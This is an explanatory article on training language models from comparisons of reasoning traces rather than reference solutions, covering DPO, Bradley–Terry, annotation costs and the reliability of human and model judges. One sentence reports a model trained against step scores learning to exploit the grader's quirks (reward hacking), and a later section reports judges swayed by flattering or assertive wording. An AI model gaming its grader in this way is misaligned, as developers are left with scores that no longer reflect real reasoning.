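# Training language models on comparisons of reasoning traces instead of reference solutions

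## Reasoning traces, reference solutions and comparisons

The most direct way to teach a language model to solve problems is to give it worked solutions to imitate. Comparisons provide weaker supervision. Each one consists of two attempts at the same problem and a label marking the better one. The label can come from a person, another model or an automatic check, and in principle nobody has to write an ideal solution. The approach suits mathematics and other multi-step problems, where an attempt can be right in one place and wrong in another.

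### Traces and their probabilities

A reasoning trace is the text of the steps that a model writes on the way to its final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count the answer as the last step. Some newer models separate the answer from the trace. For example, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an openly released model family, writes a "thinking trace" and then an answer (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The difference hardly matters for training, since the model produces both as one stream of text.

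Suppose a shop reduces a 50-dollar jacket by 20% and then adds 10% tax. Here are four attempts to calculate what the customer pays. The correct answer is 44 dollars.

| Trace | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | The discount leaves 40; with the tax that makes 44. | 44 |
| B | The discount leaves 38; the tax is 6; together 44. | 44 |
| C | The discount leaves 40; the tax is 4; together 45. | 45 |
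| D | 20% off and 10% on make 10% off, which leaves 45. | 45 |

Anyone who checks only the answer will pass A and B and fail C and D. Reading the steps shows that B contains two errors that cancel, because 38 is two dollars too low and 6 is two dollars too high. C uses the right method but has a slip in the last addition. D rests on a misunderstanding, because the two percentages apply to different amounts.

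A model writes a trace one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, describe a language model as a collection of probability distributions: for any text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole trace *y* for a problem *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

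$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Suppose the model gives 40 a probability of 0.7 and 38 a probability of 0.05 after the words "the discount leaves". It is then fourteen times as likely to continue with A's number as with B's. Long traces have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities (here the sum is about −21). Training works by shifting these probabilities, whatever the teaching material.

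### Three ways to judge one trace by itself

Developers can check a single trace against a reference solution, a reference answer or a score. All three are absolute targets, meaning they don't require a second trace.

A reference solution is a complete worked solution that the developers take as correct. GSM8K, a much-used set of grade-school word problems, has one for every question. Learning from it usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model so that the given text becomes more probable. In symbols, SFT minimises

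$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as training the model to mimic "golden" responses. With trace A as the reference solution, the model gets a target for every token, which is a lot of information, but all of it is about one text. Multiplying 50 by 0.8 and then by 1.1 would be just as good, but SFT on trace A gives no credit for it. SFT also never shows the model trace B as an example to avoid. Lahlou and colleagues argue that SFT makes models overfit to the solutions in the training set, but their own evidence is thin. After SFT on GSM8K, accuracy on a harder set of algebra questions fell from 31.5% to 30.7%, a difference of two questions out of 254.

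A model can also write reference solutions. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) examines the setup in which a strong model writes the traces and a smaller one learns from them, with both trace and answer included in the SFT loss. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million such traces from two teacher models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). At that scale, "reference" describes how the developers use a text and doesn't guarantee that every step in it is sound.

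The reference answer is just the number 44, and a program checks whether the trace ends with it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this check as a training signal. The model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for each match, so it can reach the answer by any route, including trace B's.

Traces like B are common, but how common depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 were correct and clean, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a false step. About 16% of the right answers therefore contained a false step, though this figure is slightly uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong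 Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning in 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models of seven or eight billion parameters. It counts a trace as flawed if its reasoning score falls below a cutoff, which is a looser standard than containing a false step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) helps explain the difference. A panel of models flagged about one defect per correct-answer trace on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, but only 0.17 fatal defects per trace.

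Cancelling errors are only one way a flawed trace can reach the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a test of whether models reason faithfully from a given text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. In some cases the model had relied on a memorised fact that happened to be true, and in others it had corrected itself later.

This matters for training because an answer check gives such traces full reward. Uesato and colleagues compared two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The first was trained to imitate human-written solutions, while the second learned from whether its final answers were correct, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, however, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a wrong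 step. The human raters disagreed so often that the ranges around these two figures overlap, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

A score grades a trace on a fixed scale. An answer check gives only 0 or 1 for the final answer, but a score can also reflect the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels marking individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a reward model (a model whose output is a grade) to predict whether each step is correct. They score a whole trace by multiplying the step probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct. If the reward model gave both steps of trace A 0.95, A would score about 0.90. If it gave B's first step 0.1, B could not score above 0.1. The scores would therefore distinguish A from B, which the answer check could not do.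 However, adding a step can never raise the product, so a long correct trace may score below a short one. The reward model also makes errors. *VeriGate* (2026) points to cases where a model trained directly against step scores learned to exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better.

### What a comparison supplies

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of two traces for the same problem, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The pair (A chosen, B rejected) contains the information that the answer check missed, and so does (C chosen, D rejected). Neither C nor D reaches the correct answer, 44, but a model can still learn something about method from the pair because the label only ranks one trace above the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the most common way of learning from such pairs, adjusts the model's own probabilities to fit the labelled order without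 training a separate reward model.

Training on comparisons often removes the need for worked solutions but still relies on reference answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built pairs from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems, 30 per problem. Attempts whose answer matched the reference could be chosen and the others could be rejected, without anyone checking the steps. In the jacket example, the chosen trace would come from A or B and the rejected one from C or D. This rule can never pair A with B or C with D, which are the pairs a reader would add. It can also prefer B, which has two errors, to C, which has one, though many teachers would give C the higher mark. Pang and colleagues still used a few worked solutions, adding the human-written solution to the candidates for the chosen side on problems that the model might never get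 right.

Lahlou and colleagues took their chosen steps straight from the dataset's reference solutions and made the rejected ones by altering digits or by asking a weaker model. Their comparisons therefore add a wrong alternative to the reference solution instead of replacing it. The worked solution and the reference answer can both be left out only when a person or a model reads both traces and picks one, and even then the reader may rely on them. Uesato and colleagues, for instance, showed their annotators the GSM8K solution next to the model's attempt when asking for the first major mistake. So "trained on preferences" doesn't specify how much absolute information went into the labels.

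### From an order to a number

Training needs quantities to adjust, and a label such as "A over B" is not yet a quantity. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each trace has a hidden quality score *s*, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one trace to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

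Lambert uses the right-hand form, a sigmoid of the score difference, to derive DPO in *Lecture 6*. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% at a difference of 1 and 88% at a difference of 2, and it rises more slowly from there. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, so the scale has no natural zero and a high score does not mean that a trace is correct.

In practice, people collect choices and use the formula to find the scores that make those choices most probable. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) works through a taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons, in which nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 against each other. Both were compared with versions 1 and 2, which is enough to place them on one scale. Their fitted values, which correspond to *e* raised to the score, are 0.229 and 0.143, so version 3 should be preferred to version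 4 about 62% of the time.

This convenience depends on the assumption that quality can be measured on a single scale. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food tests well. When it failed, one of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked, which probably swayed the judges whenever that product came up. Traces could easily cause the same problem, since one may be correct but hard to follow and another may be clear but contain a small mistake.

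### From handwriting to reasoning steps

The comparison method began in psychology. In 1927 Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to turn repeated judgments of "better" or "heavier" into a scale, both for lifted weights and for handwriting and children's drawings, whose quality has no physical unit. Two years later Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula now called Bradley–Terry for chess competition. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reached it again in 1952, using the taste of roast pork as an example. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the program to maximise it. They asked for comparisons because people found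 them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Work on reasoning steps started separately, with absolute labels. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution. A year later Lightman and colleagues did the same kind of labelling on a much larger scale and on harder mathematics. Selecting among many attempts by their step scores solved 78% of a set of test problems.

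DPO appeared in May 2023, and Pang, Lahlou and their colleagues applied it to reasoning traces in separate 2024 papers. Comparisons have not become the main training method since then. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe since DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. Olmo 3's developers added preference pairs between those two stages. They trained its reasoning version with SFT on the 2.3 million machine-written traces, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and saw gains at each stage.

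## Why a ranking costs less than a reference solution

The cost of supervision has four parts: writing a solution, scoring an attempt on a scale, choosing between two attempts, and generating the attempts. Suppose that writing one solution costs *w*, generating one attempt costs *g* and making one comparison costs *c*. Ranking *k* attempts with *m* comparisons is then cheaper than writing a solution if

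$$k\,g + m\,c < w$$

Generating the traces is usually the smallest expense because a computer does it, and developers can reduce it further by pairing the outputs of two small models. Writing a reference solution requires someone who can solve the problem and set out every step. The cost of comparing traces depends mostly on how much there is to read.

Published figures for comparisons vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference pairs for training reward models, reports that each pair takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes of human work and costs $0.10 to $0.70. Long texts take more time. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) advise spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports and require at least three annotators per pair, so one label takes at least 30 to 45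 minutes of work. These figures show that comparisons can be cheap, but calculating the savings would require a comparable price for expert-written solutions.

Most of the time spent comparing two answers seems to go into reading them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. The choice alone gives one training pair, but the marked passages gave about ten, because each disliked passage led to an extra pair. Someone who only ranks two long traces usually leaves out much of what they noticed while reading.

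### Why judging can be easier than writing

Some problems take far less work to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 works. Comparing traces can be easier still, because the reader only has to check where they differ. In the jacket example, traces A and C both reduce the price to 40 dollars and differ only in the final total. A reader can choose A by checking the tax and the last addition, without solving the problem first.

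Scoring also involves reading without writing, but it needs a scale that all readers use the same way. Suppose a strict reader gives trace C 5 out of 10 and a lenient reader gives trace D 6. D ranks higher, although both readers might have preferred C if they had seen the two together. In a direct comparison, a reader's strictness applies to both traces and cancels out. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018) similarly note in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* that turning scores into preferences loses the size of the difference but can remove biases that came from the scoring.

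Mark schemes are the usual remedy for inconsistent scores, but *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) notes that they can be burdensome to write and to train markers on. A comparison needs some shared idea of "better", but nobody has to define what work at a given score looks like.

### Do scores always carry more information?

Scores seem like better value than comparisons because they can carry more information. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison can take only two, and anyone who has scores can sort them to get the comparisons. According to the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data cannot add information to it. This suggests that an estimate based on comparisons should never beat one based on scores.

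The argument assumes that people compare two items by silently scoring both. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 workers, each paid 20 cents and randomly assigned to score the items or compare them in pairs. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had true answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

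The journal version, Shah et al. (2016), revised several of the figures. In the table, the first number in each cell is for direct comparison and the second for scoring.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2016 | Median time, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
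| Number of misspelled words | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Frequency of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the 2014 results, comparing had the lower error in all seven tasks, and city distances looked like the strongest evidence. In the revised results, comparing has the lower error in six, and the gap is large only for circles and piano notes. Any real gap still refutes the argument, because if people produced scores and comparisons in the same way, sorted scores should be at least as accurate as direct comparisons. Differences in strictness between workers can't explain the gap, because the conversion only compared scores from the same worker. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring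 each one.

Several of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, therefore ran a significance test on six of the seven tasks together, leaving out the circles. They tested 2,017 direct comparisons against 1,671 converted scores. Randomly reshuffling the two groups would produce a difference as large as the real one about three times in a thousand (*p* = 0.003). This supports the claim that the two methods give different data, but it doesn't show which is more accurate.

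Workers who compared items finished between 27% and 56% sooner than workers who scored them, but they appear to have given one answer for every two items, while the scorers gave one per item. Each comparison took roughly 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a score, so the time saving came from replacing two scores with one comparison.

Lower error per answer doesn't guarantee a better final estimate, because each comparison gives less information. Shah and colleagues (2014) therefore combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers from each group, and repeated this 100 times, for the three tasks where it was possible. Comparisons gave the more accurate ranking in all three. They were also closer to the true values for piano notes (an error of 0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330), but scores were slightly closer for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). The city result is doubtful.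 *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) printed it unchanged next to the revised error rate, and it includes a rank correlation near zero for the scores, which is hard to reconcile with an error of only 20%.

Their theory explains why the noise matters so much. With *n* scores spread evenly over *d* items, the average squared error per item is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2\, d}{n}$$

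where $\sigma_c$ is the typical size of a scoring error. For comparisons, the error also shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*, but with a different noise level and an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't favour either method. The bounds on the extra factor are too loose to say exactly when comparing wins, so the practical advice is to collect a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measure the noise.

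### What mathematics exams add

Judging circles or piano notes is very different from judging worked solutions. The closest human evidence comes from education, where ranking students' work through many paired choices is called comparative judgement. Jones and Inglis (2015), in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, gave 750 students aged 14 or 15 an unusually open mathematics paper and had their scripts assessed in two ways. Three teachers with at least ten years' experience marked them with a 16-page mark scheme. Separately, 15 judges, some with far less experience, made 3,607 paired choices, to which the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model.

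To measure reliability, they had other people repeat both procedures on about 250 scripts. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.91 and the two rankings at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Marks and rankings also correlated at 0.86 over all 750 scripts. Comparing was slightly less consistent than careful marking, but it didn't require the mark scheme or a team made up entirely of experts.

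It is less clear whether comparison saved time. The judges were paid on the assumption that they would make 50 choices an hour, which comes to 72 hours in total, or nearly six minutes per script. The study does not report a marking time to compare with this. Walland and Benton (2026) warn in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that, for exam boards, faster judgements may not make up for having to judge each script many times. In their own study of 150 English essays, 15 markers made 100 choices each, or 1,500 in all. A single marker would mark each essay once, so comparison would save time only if a choice took less than a tenth as long as marking an essay.

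Comparative judgement may also be reliable partly because each script is judged several times. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* argues that the method amounts to having several people mark each script with a very simple mark scheme. If so, part of its reliability comes from averaging over judges, and scores from several quick readers might be just as reliable.

Preference training needs less information from comparisons than an exam does. An exam needs a dependable position for every student. After analysing 101 datasets, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) suggest in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. A developer can train on a single labelled pair without knowing where either trace ranks among the others. The education figures are therefore a better guide to the work needed for a reliable scale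 than to the work needed for a training pair.

### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Eight traces for one problem form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, but a full ranking doesn't need all of them. One can sort the traces in three rounds:

1. Compare the traces two by two, which takes 4 comparisons and gives four ordered pairs.
2. Merge the pairs into two ordered groups of four by repeatedly comparing the best remaining trace from each side. Each merge takes at most 3 comparisons, so this round takes at most 6.
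3. Merge the two groups of four in the same way, with at most 7 comparisons.

Ranking eight traces takes at most 17 comparisons if the order of the remaining pairs is inferred. For example, if A beats C and C beats D, nobody has to compare A with D. Finding only the best trace takes 7 comparisons. At the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 17 comparisons would cost between $1.70 and $11.90, and all 28 between $2.80 and $19.60. For a short word problem, writing the solution could easily be cheaper than the full ranking.

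One wrong label can put several traces in the wrong place when sorting, so with fallible judges it makes sense to collect more comparisons than the minimum. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts judge paintings, uses 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 works, although sorting would need at most 237. In a trial run with a language model as the judge, scores from its choices on 612 pairs had a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores from its choices on all 1,225. The trial did not test whether those choices were good.

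The choice of pairs matters too. If a developer compares each trace only with the next one in a chain, the two ends are connected only through all the comparisons in between, and the errors add up. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed that, for the same number of labels, this can give much larger errors than spreading the comparisons over all pairs. Comparing every trace with one common trace also avoids the problem.

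A comparison costs less than a reference solution, but it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, because it has only two possible outcomes. If the judge picks the wrong trace 20% of the time, as workers did with the piano notes, the maximum falls to about 0.28 bits. Labelling all 28 pairs of eight traces gives at most about 15.3 bits about the ranking, because that is enough to identify one of the 40,320 possible orders.

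A reference solution contains far more information than a ranking. Even the 200-token trace from the previous section, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 per token, contains about 30 bits. Much of that information concerns wording rather than mathematics, so the figure overstates the advantage, but the difference is still large. Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this trade-off in *Comparative Separation*, when testing whether software treats two groups of people equally. They needed twice as many labelled pairs as single labels for the same statistical power, and considered this acceptable because comparisons are easier to make.

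### What a single reference solution misses

A reference solution describes only one route to the answer. No More Marking's *Using comparative judgement to assess mathematical reasoning* includes this problem from a test in which 142 teachers compared the work of 1,776 students. Ari has some cookies and some boxes. With seven cookies in each box, one box stays empty. With six in each, every box is full and one cookie is left over. How many cookies are there?

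One student might call the number of boxes *b* and solve 7(*b* − 1) = 6*b* + 1 to get 8 boxes and 49 cookies. Another might try different numbers of boxes until one works. A third might start with six cookies in each box and empty the last one. Its six cookies and the spare make seven, enough to add one to each remaining box, so there must be seven remaining boxes with seven cookies each, or 49 cookies in total.

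Imitating one route earns no direct credit for the others, as with trace A in the jacket example. Developers can add more reference solutions, but each one costs extra, and no list will include every valid approach. Mark schemes have the same problem. When Jones and Inglis asked teachers about their open exam paper, twelve said it would be hard to mark, and one of them explained that the range of possible answers ruled out a standard answer. A person comparing two traces can accept a route that nobody wrote down beforehand. They can also prefer the clearer of two correct solutions, while checking both against a reference answer of 49 would score them equally.

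### When the advantage disappears

Paying people for comparisons makes little sense when only the answer matters and a program can check it. Once someone has supplied the answer 44, the program can grade any number of attempts at almost no cost. It can also produce preference pairs without human labels by matching right answers with wrong ones, as Pang and colleagues did. Human comparisons are still useful for pairs such as A and B, which reach the same answer, one by sound steps and the other by unsound ones.

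A reader may have to solve the task before being able to judge a long or difficult trace. Jones and Inglis asked their judges to work through the exam themselves before they started. That effort was spread over hundreds of choices, but a reader who sees only one pair per problem has to solve the problem and read both traces to make a single choice. Writing the solution down may then add little work. Rushing the judgments doesn't solve this. At the assumed rate of 50 choices an hour, judges would have had 72 seconds to compare two 11-page scripts, and Jones and Inglis themselves questioned whether such long exams suited the method.

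A ranking also can't supply a good trace that the model never produced. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of being good, the chance that none of *k* attempts is good is

$$(1-p)^k$$

At a success rate of 10%, eight attempts all fail 43% of the time. At 1%, they all fail 92% of the time, and the model needs 100 attempts on average to produce one good trace. The model may still learn something about method from comparing failures, as with traces C and D, but the top-ranked trace is just the least bad attempt. On problems like these, a written solution can give the model a route that it would rarely or never find by itself.

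## How reliably people and models judge which trace is better

A comparison gives a useful label only if the judge picks the better trace, and "better" can mean several things. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical general-purpose instruction, which tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A developer who wants labels for reasoning can ask for something narrower. Four such instructions would rank the traces of the jacket problem like this:

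| Prefer the trace with... | Ranking | Place of B |
|---|---|---|
| the correct final answer | A and B, then C and D | joint first |
| the correct final answer, then the sounder steps | A, B, C, D | second |
| the better method, then fewer slips | A, C, B, D | third |
| the fewest false steps | A, then C and D, then B | last |

Trace A ranks first under every set of instructions. C ranks above B unless judges are told that the final answer matters most. That instruction reverses their order, so the same two traces would train the model in the opposite direction.

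When the instruction leaves this open, judges decide it in different ways. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 language models to compare pairs of responses, first overall and then on separate qualities such as clarity and detail. Even when two models picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the separate qualities (leaving out two models with severe position bias). Much of the disagreement therefore came from how they weighed the qualities, which a clearer instruction might fix. But when the winners differed, the models agreed only 66.0% of the time on which response had the more correct final answer, and a clearer instruction can't help a judge that doesn't know which answer is right.

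### The labelling procedure

A judge can follow an instruction about steps only if it sees the whole trace and not just the final answer. In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), which trains models on exam questions about chest X-rays, a model judge receives the X-ray report, the question, the official answer and both traces. The judge must apply seven listed criteria, including correct reasoning, consistency and clarity, and decide based on content, not length. The developers randomize the order of the traces, require the judge to name one winner, and discard any reply in the wrong format.

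Randomizing the order of the two traces stops a judge's preference for one position from always favouring the same kind of trace, but that preference can still make individual labels wrong. Showing every pair in both orders exposes these cases but requires twice as many judgments. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used both orders and recorded a tie if they gave different winners. They also ran their model judges five times and took the majority vote.

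The simplest way to handle a tie in training data is to drop the pair. This makes the remaining labels more accurate but biases the training set towards pairs that are easy to judge. Forcing a choice keeps the hard pairs, but their labels may be little better than random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that identical requests produced different verdicts most often when the two responses were nearly equal, so repeated runs help to identify the hard pairs.

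Human labels need an agreement check too. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators grade each of 1,200 model responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". Even with a reference solution in front of them, all three gave the same definite grade to only 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped 14% of the responses because the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure.

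### How often model judges pick the correct response

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a widely used test of whether a model can recognise a correct response. They sampled several GPT-4o responses to each of a set of difficult questions with known answers, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong responses. They then paired a right response with a wrong one for each question, which gave 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because both responses in a pair come from the same model, a judge can't rely much on differences in style.

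GPT-4o picked the correct response in 56.6% of the pairs, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, in 80.9%. The best judges now make few mistakes on this test. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. Tan and colleagues scored the older models more strictly, counting a judge as wrong if its choice changed with the order of the responses. Subramanian averaged the results from the two orders, so random guessing would score about 50% under that rule, compared with 25% under Tan and colleagues' rule.

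Judges do much better when they can reason before answering. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, improved from 65.6% to 84.0% when Subramanian let it write up to 4,000 tokens first, though each judgment then took a median of 117 seconds on a laptop. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also found a need for reasoning when it compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality and safety, where the verdict is often clear from reading the responses, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work it out.

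Judging is not always easier than solving. When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the JudgeBench questions to solve, it got 54.6% right, almost the same as its score as a judge. But the results differed by subject. In mathematics, it solved 58.9% of the questions and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, while in coding it solved 73.8% and judged only 59.5% correctly. The other three models in this experiment also judged better than they solved in mathematics and worse in coding. These results support the idea that checking takes less skill than solving, at least for mathematical traces.

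High JudgeBench scores don't show that a judge can rank A above B, because every pair contains one right and one wrong response. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tested how well models judge reasoning steps on problems that combine text and images. When the two traces were of similar length, accuracy mostly fell between 50% and 70%, and it was lower when both traces came from the same model than when they came from different models. Preference training often uses pairs from the same model, as Pang and colleagues did.

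A judge can also pick the right trace for a bad reason. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between original machine-learning research designs and copies with a planted flaw, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers examined cases where a model chose correctly in only one order, which could easily have been lucky guesses. Another model read the explanations for these correct choices and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had still identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. *RankJudge* (2026), a newer test of judges on long conversations, also scores judges on whether they identify the turn that contains the flaw.

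### Giving the judge a reference answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested what a judge gains from a correct solution. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, with corrected solutions. From the graded responses they made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. They then measured how well the model judges agreed with the human experts using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

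$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels and no ties, a kappa of 0.30 means 65% agreement and a kappa of 0.83 means about 92%. The table separates questions the judge could answer itself from those it could not.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
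|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without help, Phi 4 judged no better than chance on questions it couldn't answer itself. Letting a judge write its own reference answer improved its judgments when it knew the answer, but made GPT-4o's judgments worse when GPT-4o didn't. Current models can answer far more questions than these older ones, but the pattern suggests that judging errors will concentrate on a developer's hardest problems.

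The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across five judges was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own references after people had verified them, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. References can also be wrong accidentally. Of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the existing test, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can verify model-written references instead of writing their own. That could save a lot of time, since the experts took about an hour to write, clean and verify each finance question and its solution.

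Newer judges also benefit from a reference answer. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short one for each problem and gave it to 14 decision models. Eleven of them then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, and the smallest model's score rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. But the reference also changed the task, because the models only had to say whether each response's final answer agreed with it. Such a check can't separate A from B unless the instruction also asks about the steps.

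References can make judges less accurate when a task has many good answers. On RewardBench 2, a broader test with four responses per question, Subramanian's reference method was less accurate than plain comparison for the strongest decision models (for example, 79.1% against 86.7% for d1-ultra). Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, similarly found that a correct reference summary did not help a judge spot unsupported claims in news summaries, and that adding it to the source article removed most of the benefit of the article. The reference did help on questions with a single answer. Reasoning problems often have one correct answer but many valid routes to it, so showing a reference answer seems safer than showing a complete reference solution, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

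### What else sways a judge

Comparison may make judges more sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses the judge models preferred. They then told a model to make the losing response sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and asked the judges again. The preference flipped in about 35% of comparisons. When the same judges scored each response from 1 to 7 instead, the order flipped in about 9% of cases.

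This looks like a strong argument for scores, and it conflicts with the human experiments with circles and piano notes. Part of the reason is probably that scores are too coarse to register small differences. When Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on responses that followed all instructions equally well, scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, and direct comparison in 2% to 7%. The ties were correct here, and the judges making direct comparisons were inventing differences. But a scale that produces so many ties may also miss a real difference between two good traces. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that models' scores bunch near the top of the scale and vary from run to run.

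Comparison seems riskiest when the traces are close in quality. Tripathi and colleagues also made some responses break one, two or three of the instructions. Without assertive wording, both comparison and scoring usually ranked the better response first, especially when the other broke several instructions. Assertive wording in the worse response made comparisons much less accurate, mostly when that response broke only one or two instructions, but barely affected the scores. All the judges were open models from 2024, so the percentages may be different for newer models.

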